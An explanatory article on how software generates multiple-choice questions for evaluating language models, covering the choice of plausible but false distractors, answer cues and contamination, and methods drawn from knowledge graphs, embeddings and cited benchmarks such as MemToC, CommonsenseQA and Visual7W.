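# Automatically generated multiple-choice questions for evaluating language models: choosing wrong options and avoiding answer leakage

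## The parts of a multiple-choice item and how software builds one

A multiple-choice question asks a test-taker to pick an answer from a short list. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace the format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly proposed in Kansas in 1914. The US Army used it in intelligence tests three years later, and it spread through schools, university admissions and driving tests once engineers found ways to score answer sheets automatically. It has since become a standard way to test large language models. By the same paper's count, multiple-choice tasks made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 79% of those on the OpenLLM leaderboard.

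For a long time, people wrote multiple-choice questions by hand. Software can now produce them by the thousand from records, documents and knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between things). The source supplies the right answer but seldom suitable wrong ones, and finding those is the hard part.

### The basic terms

Balepur and colleagues illustrate the format with a school science question: "Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what?" The options are fuel, energy, matter and electricity. Test developers call the question and its options together an *item*. The question is the *stem* (*q*), the option that counts as correct (energy) is the *key* (*a*), and the other three options are *distractors*. If *C* is the set of all the options, the distractors are *C* \ {*a*}.

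The *chance level* is the score expected from random guessing, which is 1/*k* for *k* options, or 25% on a four-option test. A multiple-choice score means little without it. In *Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale*, Gokdemir, Getty and colleagues (2025) generated a test of radiation and cancer biology with seven options per item, so chance is about 14%. TinyLlama, a very small model, scored 17.6%, which is slightly above chance on this test but would be clearly below chance on a four-option test.

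Item response theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, builds guessing into its account of how people answer. In the version that Guinet, Omidvar-Tehrani and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Task-Specific Exam Generation*, applied to machine-made exams, a test-taker of ability θ gets item *i* right with probability

*g*ᵢ + (1 − *g*ᵢ) / (1 + exp(−*d*ᵢ(θ − *b*ᵢ))).

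Here *b*ᵢ is the item's difficulty, *d*ᵢ is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers, and *g*ᵢ is the probability of getting it right by guessing. For a random guess among four options, *g*ᵢ is 0.25. A *cue* is a property of an item that helps a test-taker identify the key without the knowledge under test. Cues raise *g*ᵢ, which raises the score of someone who knows nothing.

### Why evaluators generate items

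One reason to generate questions automatically is the number needed. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, has 448 items. *EAIRA* (2025), which describes a method for evaluating models as research assistants, calls for thousands, with more added as models improve. Gokdemir's group generated 173,318 candidate questions, before filtering, from about 22,000 papers and abstracts.

Age is another problem with published tests. A test stays the same while new models train on web text that may well include it. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, count this among the main weaknesses of the established tests. Software can write new questions whenever an evaluator needs them. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) generates them from facts that changed after a model's training data ended.

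Public tests also cover few of the subjects a particular user cares about. A company that wants to know whether a model can answer questions about its own manuals has to make a test from them. Guinet and colleagues at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm, made one of their exams from 1,249 AWS troubleshooting pages.

Finally, scoring is simple because a program only has to compare the chosen letter with the key. Free-text answers usually need a second language model as judge, which adds cost and a new source of error. A drawback of multiple choice, Balepur and colleagues point out, is that people rarely ask chatbots to choose from a list. They estimate that about 7% of queries in one collection of ChatGPT conversations ask for anything like it.

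Majurski and Matuszek compared generated questions with human-written ones on twelve question-answering datasets. The generated questions ranked models in nearly the same order as the human-written ones (a rank correlation of 0.91), though the accuracies agreed less closely (0.74). This is encouraging evidence that generated stems and keys measure what human-written ones do, but it is much weaker evidence about distractors. Eleven of the twelve human datasets lacked suitable multiple-choice items, so a language model had to rework them, writing wrong options where there were none. Most of the comparison therefore had machine-written distractors on both sides.

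### From a fact to a finished item

Suppose an evaluator has a table that lists 100 scientists with their birthplaces, fields and the years they won a prize. The evaluator wants one question about each scientist's birthplace. Forty of the scientists were born in Paris, and the other 60 were born in 19 other cities.

*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) notes that surveys of automatic question generation describe much the same sequence of steps for any source. The sequence is older than today's language models.

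To choose a fact from a table, the software picks a cell. Choosing one from a document takes more work. Majurski and Matuszek split each document at its section breaks, had a model list topics in each section that would make hard questions for an expert, and generated one question per topic. Splitting the document helps spread the questions across it.

**Writing the stem.** A template such as "What is the birthplace of {scientist}?" is enough for the table. The pipeline in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) makes a more elaborate template from a question about whether soil moisture correlates with stomatal conductance (a measure of gas exchange in leaves). It replaces both quantities with placeholders and fills them from the columns of another dataset. When a language model writes the stem from a document, it tends to refer to that document, which the test-taker won't see.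 Guinet and colleagues therefore discard any stem that mentions "the paper" or "the documentation".

In the table, the key is the content of the cell. When the source is a document, the model writes the key along with the stem. To guard against mistakes, Majurski and Matuszek also require the model to explain why the key is right. Another model graded these keys against the source passages, and those written by reasonably large models averaged above 9.5 out of 10.

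Guinet and colleagues observe that a model given a document can write a question and its correct answer fairly easily, because the text contains everything it needs, but that good wrong answers, or distractors, are considerably harder to write. Some facts have obvious close alternatives. For a question about the year in which French ships defended the fortress of Louisbourg (1757), Meta's Llama 3.3 model generated 1755, 1756 and 1758. For a birthplace, the table contains 19 other cities, and the evaluator needs a rule for choosing three.

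Most candidate items fail the checking step. Gokdemir's group had a model rate every item from 1 to 10 for clarity, accuracy, the plausibility of its distractors and its educational value. They kept those that scored at least 7, which left 16,680 items, fewer than one in ten. The *EAIRA* team accepted 25% of its items. *KNIGHT* (2026), which generates items from knowledge graphs, has a model answer five questions about each one: whether the wording is clear, whether exactly one option is marked as correct, whether all four options are distinct, whether the key follows from the source, and whether the item is on topic. An item can pass all five even if a distractor is also true, because none of the questions tests whether the other options are false. It can also pass if its options give the key away.

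Language models tend to put the correct answer in some positions more often than others. The model that wrote the AWS exam and three other exams put it first about 40% of the time, so Guinet and colleagues shuffled the options at random. After shuffling, always choosing the same letter scored between 27% and 30% on the four exams, close to the chance level of 25%.

### Three demands on a distractor

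A distractor has to be false, but it also has to be plausible given the stem, or nobody will choose it. A test-taker who cannot see the stem should not be able to tell the distractor from the key.

The first two requirements for a distractor, that it be plausible and that it be objectively wrong, are familiar from education and appear in *A Survey on Automated Distractor Evaluation in Multiple-Choice Tasks* (Benedetto, Taslimipoor and Buttery, 2025). They are hard to meet together because the most tempting wrong answers are close to the truth, and some turn out to be correct. Guinet and colleagues found that their model often wrote distractors that reworded the correct answer or were correct but incomplete.

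One of their sample items shows the problem. In the stem, an engineer wants to track both the total storage in use and the number of objects in each "bucket", a container for files on Amazon's storage service. The question is which measurement to use. The key is BucketSizeBytes, which measures the storage, and one of the distractors is NumberOfObjects, which counts the objects. This distractor is highly plausible because it comes from the same page of documentation and bears directly on the engineer's task. But it and the key each answer only half of the question, so a model that picks it loses the mark for an answer as good as the official one.

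The third demand, that the key not stand out when the options are read without the stem, is less obvious, and an item can meet the other two while failing it badly. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) gives the example of an item whose options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo. Far more text concerns Paris than the other two cities, so if Paris is the key, a test-taker who leans towards the familiar name will be right without having read the question. The demand applies only to the options on their own because the stem can change which one looks prominent. If the question is which of the three is an African capital, Antananarivo stands out, as the key should to anyone who knows the subject.

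Benedetto's survey covers part of this demand by recommending distractors that match the key in length, style and grammatical form. In *HiddenPathQA* (2026), a test built from the knowledge graph Wikidata, when the key is a single entity, its distractors must be of the same type and lie within three links of it in the graph. The paper concludes that the options cannot be told apart by type or rough position in the graph, so only the relations named in the question separate the key from the rest. This holds for the two properties it controls, but two cities a few links apart can still differ greatly in how much has been written about them.

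The table of scientists has another weakness, which is visible only across the whole set of items. If the software writes one birthplace question per scientist, Paris is the key in 40 items, while each of the other 19 cities is the key in about three on average. A test-taker who notices this can do well on questions about scientists they have never heard of. How well they do depends on how often the software also offers Paris as a wrong option.

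### Answer leakage, contamination and test-wiseness

*Answer leakage* is the presence of cues in an item or a set of items. It is easy to confuse with *contamination*, the presence of test items in a model's training data, partly because researchers use "leakage" for both. Balepur and colleagues (2025) use it for test questions that end up in training data, and *AntiLeakBench* takes its name from the same problem. The pipeline in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, by contrast, rejects questions for "answer leakage", but it does so before the software generates any options, so this step cannot catch cues in the options themselves.

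*FictionalQA* (2025) describes contamination as test samples, or other information about the test set, getting into training in a way that inflates performance. Rephrased copies of the questions can be enough. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that uses language models to check items for flaws, tests separately for contamination and cues. To detect contamination, it searches the web for the stem together with the key, and a model judges whether the item itself appears there in the same or nearly the same words. A page that contains only the underlying fact does not count. By this test, 47% of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is online, and models tend to score higher on items that are online.

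Contamination and cues also need different remedies. Writing new questions, or keeping them private, protects against contamination but not against cues. If an evaluator built the birthplace test from an unpublished table, Paris would still be the key in 40 items out of 100. Perfectly matching the options in an old item doesn't stop a model from memorising it.

Educators ran into answer leakage long before anyone tested a language model. They call the skill of exploiting it *test-wiseness*. In a 1965 analysis, Millman, Bishop and Ebel defined it as the capacity to use features of a test or the testing situation to get a high score. They considered it logically independent of knowledge of the subject. Many of educators' rules for writing items are meant to remove the clues that test-wise students exploit.

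*A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide for medical teachers, includes an item that describes a sick patient and asks what a blood test will show. The five options are low blood sugar, high blood sugar, normal blood sugar, low calcium and metabolic alkalosis (blood that is too alkaline). Every patient's blood sugar is low, high or normal, so one of those three options must be true. Since the item has only one key, the last two must be wrong. A student who knows no medicine can therefore raise the chance of a correct guess from one in five to one in three without reading the stem. Evaluators check whether language models can also use such clues by hiding the stem and measuring how often the model still picks the key, which gives its choices-only accuracy.

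People differ in this skill. *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) reports on two 24-item tests covering six kinds of cue, including the length of the correct option and the words it shares with the stem. Thirty-nine entering medical students averaged 64% on one form and 66% on the other, with a standard deviation of about 14 points on each. The sample is small and the items were designed to reward spotting cues, so the averages don't show how much cues would help on an ordinary exam.

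## Turning records and knowledge graphs into questions

To make questions from a table, software first splits each row into single facts of the form (subject, relation, object), called *triples*. The row for Henri Becquerel in the table of scientists yields (Becquerel, place of birth, Paris), (Becquerel, field, physics) and (Becquerel, prize year, 1903). A knowledge graph already stores its facts as triples, with subjects and objects as nodes and relations as links between them. Several of the generators below use Wikidata, a knowledge graph that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia.

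### From a triple to an item

Each relation needs its own template, such as "In which city was {subject} born?" for place of birth. Software can fill in the template without a language model, and the answer key, which is the object of the triple, is as reliable as the table it comes from.

The wording of a template affects scores. Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture (2025), in *From Guidelines to Guarantees*, turned a World Health Organization handbook on childhood illness into a graph and wrote four templates for each of five kinds of question. Accuracy differed a good deal between templates for the same kind of question, so they recommend averaging scores over several templates.

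The distractors come from the same column of the table, which ensures that they have the same type as the key. Write *O*(*s*, *r*) for the set of all objects that the source lists for subject *s* and relation *r*. If the key is *a*, the pool of candidates is

{*o* : type(*o*) = type(*a*) and *o* ∉ *O*(*s*, *r*)}.

For Becquerel's birthplace, the pool is every city in the table except Paris, and the software might draw Warsaw, Ulm and Breslau.

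*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) builds pairs of true and false statements from Wikidata in much the same way. For example, it turns the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army into a false one by replacing the Army with the Marine Corps, another person's branch of service. The method also drops every triple whose subject and object share a word, because the shared word would reveal the answer. One of Lundin's items has this fault. It asks how to classify a 13-month-old child with "Very Severe Disease", and the correct answer is "severe".

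Requiring a distractor to share the correct answer's type can narrow the options a lot or very little, depending on the type. Wikidata often lists several types for one entity. Albert Einstein, for example, may be a human, a theoretical physicist and a Nobel laureate. *HiddenPathQA* keeps only the first type for each entity, according to a fixed order. If that type is "human", any person can match, and only the paper's other rule, that the distractor must be close to the correct answer in the graph, keeps the distractor plausible.

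The condition *o* ∉ *O*(*s*, *r*) matters whenever a subject has more than one object. For example, Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911. If the stem asks for a year in which she won one and the key is 1903, the software must also remove 1911 from the pool.

Lundin and colleagues choose distractors that match the key in type (symptom, condition, treatment and so on) and suit the child's age. Their pool excludes only the key itself, so a condition's other symptoms can appear as wrong answers. One published item asks what a 21-month-old with convulsions is most likely to have. The key is "Very Severe Disease", and one distractor is "Severe Pneumonia or Very Severe Disease", which is true whenever the key is. A physician co-author built the graph by hand and reviewed all 432 questions for the accuracy of the key, the fit of the distractors to the child's age and the clarity of the wording,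 but did not separately check that each distractor was false. The three strongest models each scored 71% or 72%. Without a count of items that have two defensible answers, it is hard to say how much of the shortfall comes from model errors.

### A missing fact is not a false one

Even the full exclusion rule works only if the source lists every true object. If the table has Curie's 1903 prize but not her 1911 prize, the software may offer 1911 as a wrong answer.

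Databases traditionally follow a *closed-world assumption*, under which any statement missing from the data is false. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), an overview of how to build knowledge bases, argues that no knowledge base is ever complete and that an *open-world assumption*, under which a missing statement may be true or false, suits them better. For example, even if a knowledge base contains 500 of Bob Dylan's songs and 1,000 artists who covered him, and Woody Guthrie is not among those artists, the right answer to whether Guthrie ever covered Dylan is "maybe".

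Some missing statements are safe to treat as false, though. If the collection lists another composer for Vanuatu's national anthem, a generator can rule out Dylan, assuming the anthem has only one composer. Likewise, a person has only one birthplace, so a single reliable entry makes every other city wrong, even if the rest of the table has gaps. This doesn't work for prizes, employers or medical treatments, because there can be several correct answers. A generator can therefore treat its data as complete for some relations and incomplete for others, which logicians call partial closed-world semantics. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) surveys ways to estimate which parts of a knowledge base are complete, including statistical patterns in the data and hints in text.

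*HiddenPathQA* describes its distractors as "provably wrong" because the chain of relations behind the question does not lead to them in Wikidata. One question asks which disease betaxolol hydrochloride can treat. The correct answer is arterial hypertension, which Wikidata links to the drug through the receptor it acts on and the gene for that receptor. Doctors also prescribe betaxolol for glaucoma. If Wikidata has no such chain to glaucoma, the rule could accept glaucoma as a distractor even though the drug treats it. A missing path in Wikidata therefore does not prove that an option is wrong.

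The paper also reports a manual inspection of the items for distractors that were not clearly wrong, which is better protection than the rule. Models given the chain of facts behind the question answered 96.5% to 97.9% of items correctly. That is good evidence that the keys are right but weak evidence about the distractors, since a model that has just read the chain of facts leading to hypertension will choose it whether or not glaucoma is also true. Missing facts do more harm in the 13.7% of items whose key is "None", because the key is wrong if any of the other four options is true.

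Distractors that happen to be true penalise test-takers who know more. If 1903 is the marked answer to a question about when Curie won a Nobel Prize and 1911 is a distractor, a test-taker who knows about both prizes has to guess, while one who has heard only of the first gets the mark. If one item in ten has a second true option, a test-taker who knows all the facts scores about 95%.

Graphs that software extracts from text have the same problem to a greater degree, because they contain only what the chosen documents mention and the software picks up. In *Generating Multiple-Choice Knowledge Questions with Interpretable Difficulty Estimation*, Şakiroğlu, Güvenir and Kaya (2026) had a language model build a graph from Wikipedia's 100 most-viewed articles. Their system, designed for education, finds distractors by searching outwards from the key for nodes of the same type. A language model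 then reads the stem with each distractor separately. If it marks any distractor as possibly correct, the system rejects the item and tries again with other facts about the same key. The system produced 156 of the 160 planned items and failed on the other four because it couldn't find enough suitable distractors.

This check can catch true facts that are missing from the graph, which no exclusion rule can do. It works best on well-known facts, so it suits these items, which are about the most connected entities in very popular articles. On an obscure subject, the checking model may have no more information than the graph. Using the model under test as the checker is also risky, because it would tend to reject items whose distractors it mistakes for correct answers, which would raise its own score.

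### Several values, several names and several levels of detail

Some generators exclude relations with more than one answer. *MAPLE* (2026), a benchmark of the facts that language models have stored, has a language model label each candidate fact SINGLE, MULTIPLE or UNSURE and keeps only the SINGLE ones. MULTIPLE covers facts with several correct answers, such as the diseases a drug treats, and facts whose answer changes over time, such as the location of a headquarters that has moved. This rule narrows the test's coverage, since it would exclude the years of Curie's prizes while keeping her birthplace.

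*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) keeps such facts and replaces the single object in the triple with the set of all valid ones. For example, it collects from Wikidata everyone who received the Nobel Prize in Physics in a particular year. A generator with the whole set can exclude every correct answer from the wrong options. It can also narrow the stem until only one answer is correct, for instance by asking when Curie won the prize in chemistry.

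Questions about facts that change over time need a date. Einstein worked in Bern, Zurich, Prague, Berlin and Princeton, so "Where did Einstein work?" has at least five right answers, while "Where did Einstein work in 1910?" has one. The source needs start and end dates for each fact, and the software must check whether each distractor was true on the date in the stem. If it checks only current values, it could accept a former employer as a distractor even though that employer was a right answer on that date.

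Two options can also be different names for the same thing. The physicist Max Born came from Breslau, a German city that became the Polish city of Wrocław in 1945. If one record uses the old name and another the new one, the software may treat them as two cities and offer Wrocław as a wrong answer to a question about Born's birthplace. Treating birthplace as a single-valued relation doesn't prevent this error, because it rules out other names only if they refer to different places. Wikidata gives each entity one identifier and lists its other names under it, so a generator can compare identifiers instead of spellings.

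Differences in the level of detail cause a similar problem. Becquerel was born in Paris, so "Paris" and "France" both correctly answer "Where was Becquerel born?" Asking "in which city" removes the ambiguity. With the broader question, if the table labels both as places, France can be chosen as a distractor. To prevent this, the software has to follow links such as "located in" and reject any option that contains the key or lies inside it.

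### Two older designs

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) reversed the exclusion rule by choosing three concepts that all share one relation with a fourth. In ConceptNet, the graph of everyday knowledge it drew on, "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" are all linked to "river" by the relation AtLocation. A template question about what one finds at a river would therefore have three right answers. To avoid this, paid online workers wrote a separate question for each concept, worded to fit that concept and neither of the others. One question asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water, and only "waterfall" fits.

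The workers then added two more distractors to each question, another concept with the same link to "river" and one they made up. Two people from a second group tried to answer each question, and the researchers kept it if at least one got it right. This removed 15% and left 12,247 questions, which cost 33 cents each.

The choice of distractors had a large effect on accuracy. BERT-large, one of the best language models of the time, scored 55.9% after training on the questions, compared with 88.9% for people and 20% for random guessing. Its score rose to 92.3% when Talmor and colleagues replaced the more difficult distractors with random concepts from the graph.

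The design is weakest when the options differ in how specific they are. In 31 of 100 questions that the researchers analysed, the key was more specific than a distractor, and BERT-large got only 35% of these right. One of these questions is where you would probably find a well-used toy car. Both "child's room" (the key) and "own home" (a distractor) are good answers, so the item partly tests whether the model prefers the more specific one.

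*MedConceptsQA* (Ben Shoham and Rappoport, 2024) contains more than 800,000 questions generated without human writers from the codes that hospitals use for diagnoses, procedures and drugs. Each question gives a code and asks for its description. The codes form a hierarchy, with broad groups at the top and specific entries below, and codes separated by fewer links are treated as more closely related. Easy questions have distractors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, medium questions from codes three to five links away, and hard questions from codes exactly two links away.

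On ICD-9-CM, a set of diagnosis codes, GPT-4 scored 95.3% on easy questions, 65.5% on medium and 47.5% on hard. The stems and keys are of the same kind at all three levels, so most of the 48-point drop must come from the distractors. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, still includes the benchmark.

Some of the difficulty may come from wrong options that are also true. A code two links away can be a sibling, but it can also be the group two levels up, whose description covers the code in question. One printed example asks for the description of the drug code B05BB04. The right answer is "electrolytes in combination with other drugs". Another option describes intravenous solutions of fluids, electrolytes and nutrients in general, which appears to be the broader group to which the code belongs. The official key is defensible because the question asks about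 this particular code, but the broader description is also true of the product. Removing every ancestor and descendant of a code from its pool of wrong options would solve the problem and keep the siblings, which are more instructive distractors.

Distance rules also require enough codes at the right distance. ICD-10 procedure codes have 190,987 easy questions but only 88,582 hard ones, so comparing difficulty levels in this vocabulary partly means comparing different codes.

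### MemToC and the limits of automatic rules

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) reports in unusual detail how often automatic rules fail. Its benchmark asks a model a factual question, shows it a software tool's output, which is sometimes wrong, and records which answer the model gives. Although this is not a multiple-choice test, the wrong outputs, which the paper calls distractors, have to be false, of the right type and believable, like the wrong options in one. When the question is who played Colonel Potter in the television series *MASH*, the right answer is Harry Morgan and the distractor is McLean Stevenson, who played another commanding officer.

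The researchers took questions from an existing test of tool use and removed duplicates and those that require calculation, which left 605. At first they drew each distractor at random from the answers to other questions of the same nominal type. A manual review rejected 167. About 106 were fragments of names, 40 had the wrong gender for the relation (such as a woman as someone's father) and nine contained part of the right answer. Others had the right type but made no sense in context, such as a canal engineer in place of a chemist.

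The final method starts with the right answer. For a question about someone's father, the software follows the "father" link in Wikidata, which avoids picking a namesake. For the wrong options, it looks for other real people with a matching occupation, gender, citizenship and period, and excludes every other value that Wikidata lists as true. For dates and years, it shifts the right answer by a set amount and keeps its format. Each question gets a *near* distractor that should be as believable as the right answer and, where possible, a *far* one that is clearly from another period or country.

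| Type of answer | Near distractor | Far distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Person | born within 45 years of the right answer | born 150 to 600 years apart, or from another country |
| Date | 15 to 1,500 days away | 18,000 to 110,000 days away |
| Year | 1 to 15 years away | 80 to 400 years away |

The software also skips anyone with articles in more than 40 language editions of Wikipedia, since a model might rule out a very famous name just by recognizing it. A multiple-choice test would need to apply the same limit to the correct answer, because a famous name would stand out among lesser-known distractors.

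Another 30 questions were excluded because they depended on an earlier question, gave away their answer or had a disputed answer. The software supplied distractors for 426 of the remaining 575. Two people wrote distractors by hand for the other 149 because Wikidata had too little information about the answers, which included creative works and historical figures. Working separately on an initial 152 questions, the two proposed the same distractor for only 46. Varlamov and colleagues do not count this disagreement as error, because a question can have several equally good wrong answers.

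All 575 records passed the programmed checks, which confirmed that no distractor was empty, the same as the right answer or the other distractor, or among the other true values in Wikidata. But people who audited samples of the automatic distractors rejected about 12%, against a target of 3%. Fixing how the software assigned types did not lower the rate. Nine of the 11 remaining failures involved pre-modern or legendary figures whose Wikidata entries give no citizenship, so the software had no citizenship to match. Missing data can therefore produce implausible distractors as well as accidentally true ones.

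Two annotators then reviewed every record. They passed 503, sent 39 back for a new distractor and excluded 33, which left 542 questions. Only 443 of these have far distractors, and they are mostly ones that the software handled, so comparisons between near and far distractors apply to the easier part of the set.

A 12% rejection rate would be more serious in a multiple-choice test, where an item usually needs three distractors. If failures were independent, about 32% of items (1 − 0.88³) would contain at least one bad distractor. Even at the 3% target, about 9% would.

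Bad distractors also change the findings. In an earlier version of the benchmark, they made models look better at resisting errors than they were. When Varlamov and colleagues replaced 271 of that version's 276 wrong tool outputs with values that annotators had judged plausible, all five models repeated the wrong output 15 to 22 percentage points more often.

### Checks before accepting an item

A generator can run most of its checks in code, and running those first takes the least work. When an item fails and no replacement distractor is available, the generator should drop the item instead of loosening the rule.

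1. Decide whether the relation allows more than one object. If it does, narrow the stem or collect the full set of true objects, and skip the subject if that set may be incomplete.
2. Add a date to the stem if the fact can change, and test every option against the source as of that date.
3. Compare options by identifier and by every recorded alternative name. Reject pairs in which one option contains the other, such as a city and its country.
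4. Match distractors to the key on type and on the attributes that make them believable, such as period or occupation. Treat a blank attribute as a failed match.
5. Look for the key, or a distinctive word from it, in the stem. Check also that the stem makes sense without the record or any earlier question.
6. Test each distractor for truth in a second source, or with a language model that is not among those under evaluation. Reject the item if the result is uncertain.
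7. Have people review a random sample of finished items, with the acceptable failure rate fixed beforehand. If 3% of all items were faulty, a sample of 99 would still come up clean about one time in 20, so a clean sample of 20 or 30 proves little. The sample should include extra items from the parts of the source with the most gaps.

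## Wrong options taken from other documents and other questions

Many sources, such as a company's manuals or an app's chat histories, are plain text, with no columns or links from which to draw wrong options. An evaluator can extract a question and its correct answer from each document but still needs distractors. One common solution is to reuse answers, or sometimes passages, that belong to other documents, users or questions.

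Reusing the right answers to other questions as distractors takes almost no effort, and it makes the distractors resemble the key in style. In *PerCoR*, Alikhani, Bagherifard and colleagues (2025) used this method to build a test of everyday reasoning in Persian, because they wanted to keep out the habits that language models show when they write wrong answers. However, a borrowed answer may not suit the new question, or it may also be correct.

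### Random, matched and nearest-neighbour sampling

Random sampling draws a question's three distractors from the keys of all the other questions in the pool. Sampling within a type or topic first narrows the pool, for instance to answers that are dates or to answers from other manuals for kitchen appliances. How well this works depends on how fine the labels are. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) prompts a language model to write distractors that share the key's "type, category, and granularity". A sampler can apply the same rule to existing answers if it has labels for all three.

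Nearest-neighbour sampling needs no labels. It relies on *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from pieces of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings **u** and **v** is their cosine similarity,

cos(**u**, **v**) = **u** · **v** / (|**u**| |**v**|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software ranks the pool by this measure and takes distractors from near the top.

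It can compare questions with questions. The nearest neighbour of "How long should the user hold the reset button?" might be "How long should the user charge the battery?", whose answer is also a length of time. It can also compare the answers themselves. Alikhani and colleagues combine several comparisons. Each of their items gives the start of a sentence and four possible endings, and the wrong endings are the true endings of other sentences. If **x**ᵢ is the embedding of the opening, **y**ᵢ that of its true ending and **z**ᵢ that of the two joined together, the score of another sentence's ending *j* is

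*s* = α cos(**x**ᵢ, **y**ⱼ) + β cos(**y**ᵢ, **y**ⱼ) + (1 − α − β) cos(**z**ᵢ, **y**ⱼ).

The software drops the true ending and picks three at random from the 20 highest-scoring endings. To set the weights α and β, the researchers tried 30 combinations and kept the one on which GPT-4o-mini scored lowest.

### Options that do not fit the question

Random sampling often produces options that no one could mistake for an answer. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, give an example from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The question is which European country was the first to abolish capital punishment, and the key is Norway. The random distractors are Chicago Bears, Ballet and 6. A test-taker who knows nothing about the history of punishment can answer correctly, because only one option is a country.

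Hiding the stem would not expose this fault. All four options are correct answers to some question in TriviaQA, and a test-taker can't identify "Norway" as the key without seeing the word "country" in the stem. Choices-only accuracy can therefore be at chance level even when the full item requires no knowledge of its subject.

The size of the effect depends on the pool. Let *p* be the probability that a randomly drawn answer has the right type. A test-taker who rules out every option of the wrong type and guesses among the rest will score, on average over four-option items,

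(1 − (1 − *p*)⁴) / 4*p*.

Suppose distractors are drawn at random from a pool in which one answer in five has the right type. On four-option questions, a model that rules out options of the wrong type and guesses among the rest would then score 74% on average. Its score falls to 25% only when every distractor has the right type. Matching distractors by type label removes the most obvious mismatches, but it can leave options that make no sense in context, as in *MemToC*'s first method.

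### Options that do not occur in the document

In reading tests, which give the test-taker a document along with the question, distractors taken from other documents can also give away the key if they don't appear in the passage. Suppose a router manual contains this passage: "If the light turns red, hold the reset button for ten seconds, then wait two minutes. The warranty lasts one year." The question is how long to hold the button, and the software takes distractors from three other manuals: 45 seconds, five minutes and three hours. All four options are lengths of time, but only "ten seconds" occurs in the passage, so a program can find the key by searching the passage for each option, without processing the question.

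The formula above also applies here if *p* is the probability that a borrowed answer occurs in the target document. If *p* is 10%, searching the document for each option scores 86%. The cue is strongest for names and exact figures, which are the easiest answers to extract and rarely recur between documents. It is just as strong when the documents are users' records. If a question asks which restaurant a user booked and the distractors are restaurants that other users booked, only the key is likely to appear in that user's history.

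Distractors from the same document remove the cue. In the router example, "two minutes" and "one year" are both in the passage, so a test-taker has to read it to see what each refers to. Hangya and colleagues took this approach with SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are phrases from Wikipedia passages. They drew distractors only from the answers to other questions about the same passage. However, in one of their items, two of the distractors hardly fit the question. It asks what we can learn by carefully examining our literature, and the options are "our history" (the key), "Lord Byron", "written records" and "corpse".

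Distractors taken from the same document can also create the opposite cue. If the software copies them word for word but a language model has paraphrased the key, the key is the only option that a search of the document does not find.

### Lessons from questions about pictures

Researchers found both problems in visual question answering, where a system gets a picture, a question about it and a list of possible answers. Chao, Hu and Sha (2017), in *Being Negative but Constructively*, studied Visual7W, a popular test with about 140,000 such questions. Its wrong answers were written by people who saw the question and the right answer but not the picture. Many of them therefore named things that were not in the picture. If the question is what animal is running and the picture shows a dog, a system that recognises the dog can rule out "tiger", "lion" and "cat".

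Chao and colleagues trained a small neural network on these items and withheld different parts of the input. With the options alone, it scored 52.9%, more than twice the chance level, partly because the wrong answers were seldom right answers to other questions. With the picture and the options, it scored 62.4%, and adding the question raised this only to 65.7%. The question helped people much more, raising their score from 75.3% to 88.4%.

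The researchers then replaced the wrong answers automatically, using two methods. The first used embeddings to find similar questions in the dataset and took their answers, which suit the question but may have nothing to do with the picture. The second took answers from different questions about the same picture, so they suit the picture but may not fit the question. A final version of each item combined the correct answer with three answers from each method, for seven options. The network's accuracy on the test questions, in percent, was as follows:

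| Input to the network | Original wrong answers | From the same picture | From similar questions | Three of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 17.7 |
| Picture and options | 62.4 | 27.3 | 55.0 | 23.6 |
| Question and options | 58.2 | 84.1 | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| Picture, question and options | 65.7 | 84.1 | 57.6 | 52.0 |
| Chance level | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 14.3 |

With wrong answers from the same picture, the network scored 84.1% whether or not it received the picture. The question was enough, since answers to "what colour?" and "how many?" do not fit a question that begins with "who". With wrong answers from similar questions, the network relied mostly on the picture, and adding the question raised accuracy by less than three points. Accuracy depended substantially on both inputs only in the combined version, where it fell by 28 points without the question and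 by 14 without the picture.

Combining the two kinds of distractor limits the score possible with partial information, but does not reduce it to chance. Suppose an item has *m* distractors from the same picture and *n* from similar questions. A test-taker who has only the question can ideally rule out the first *m* and score 1/(*n* + 1), while one who has only the picture can ideally rule out the other *n* and score 1/(*m* + 1). With three of each, both score 25%, compared with 14.3% by chance. The network scored 23.6% with only the picture, which is close to 25%. It scored 37.8% with only the question, so some answers to similar questions were still easy to tell from the key.

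The method also needs questions with enough possible answers. When the correct answer is "yes", the only sensible wrong option is "no", and yes-or-no questions made up more than a third of the validation questions in VQA, another dataset the researchers rebuilt. With the new distractors, the options-only score on VQA was 31.2%, the same as with the original 18 options. When the researchers removed the yes-or-no questions, it was 23.6%.

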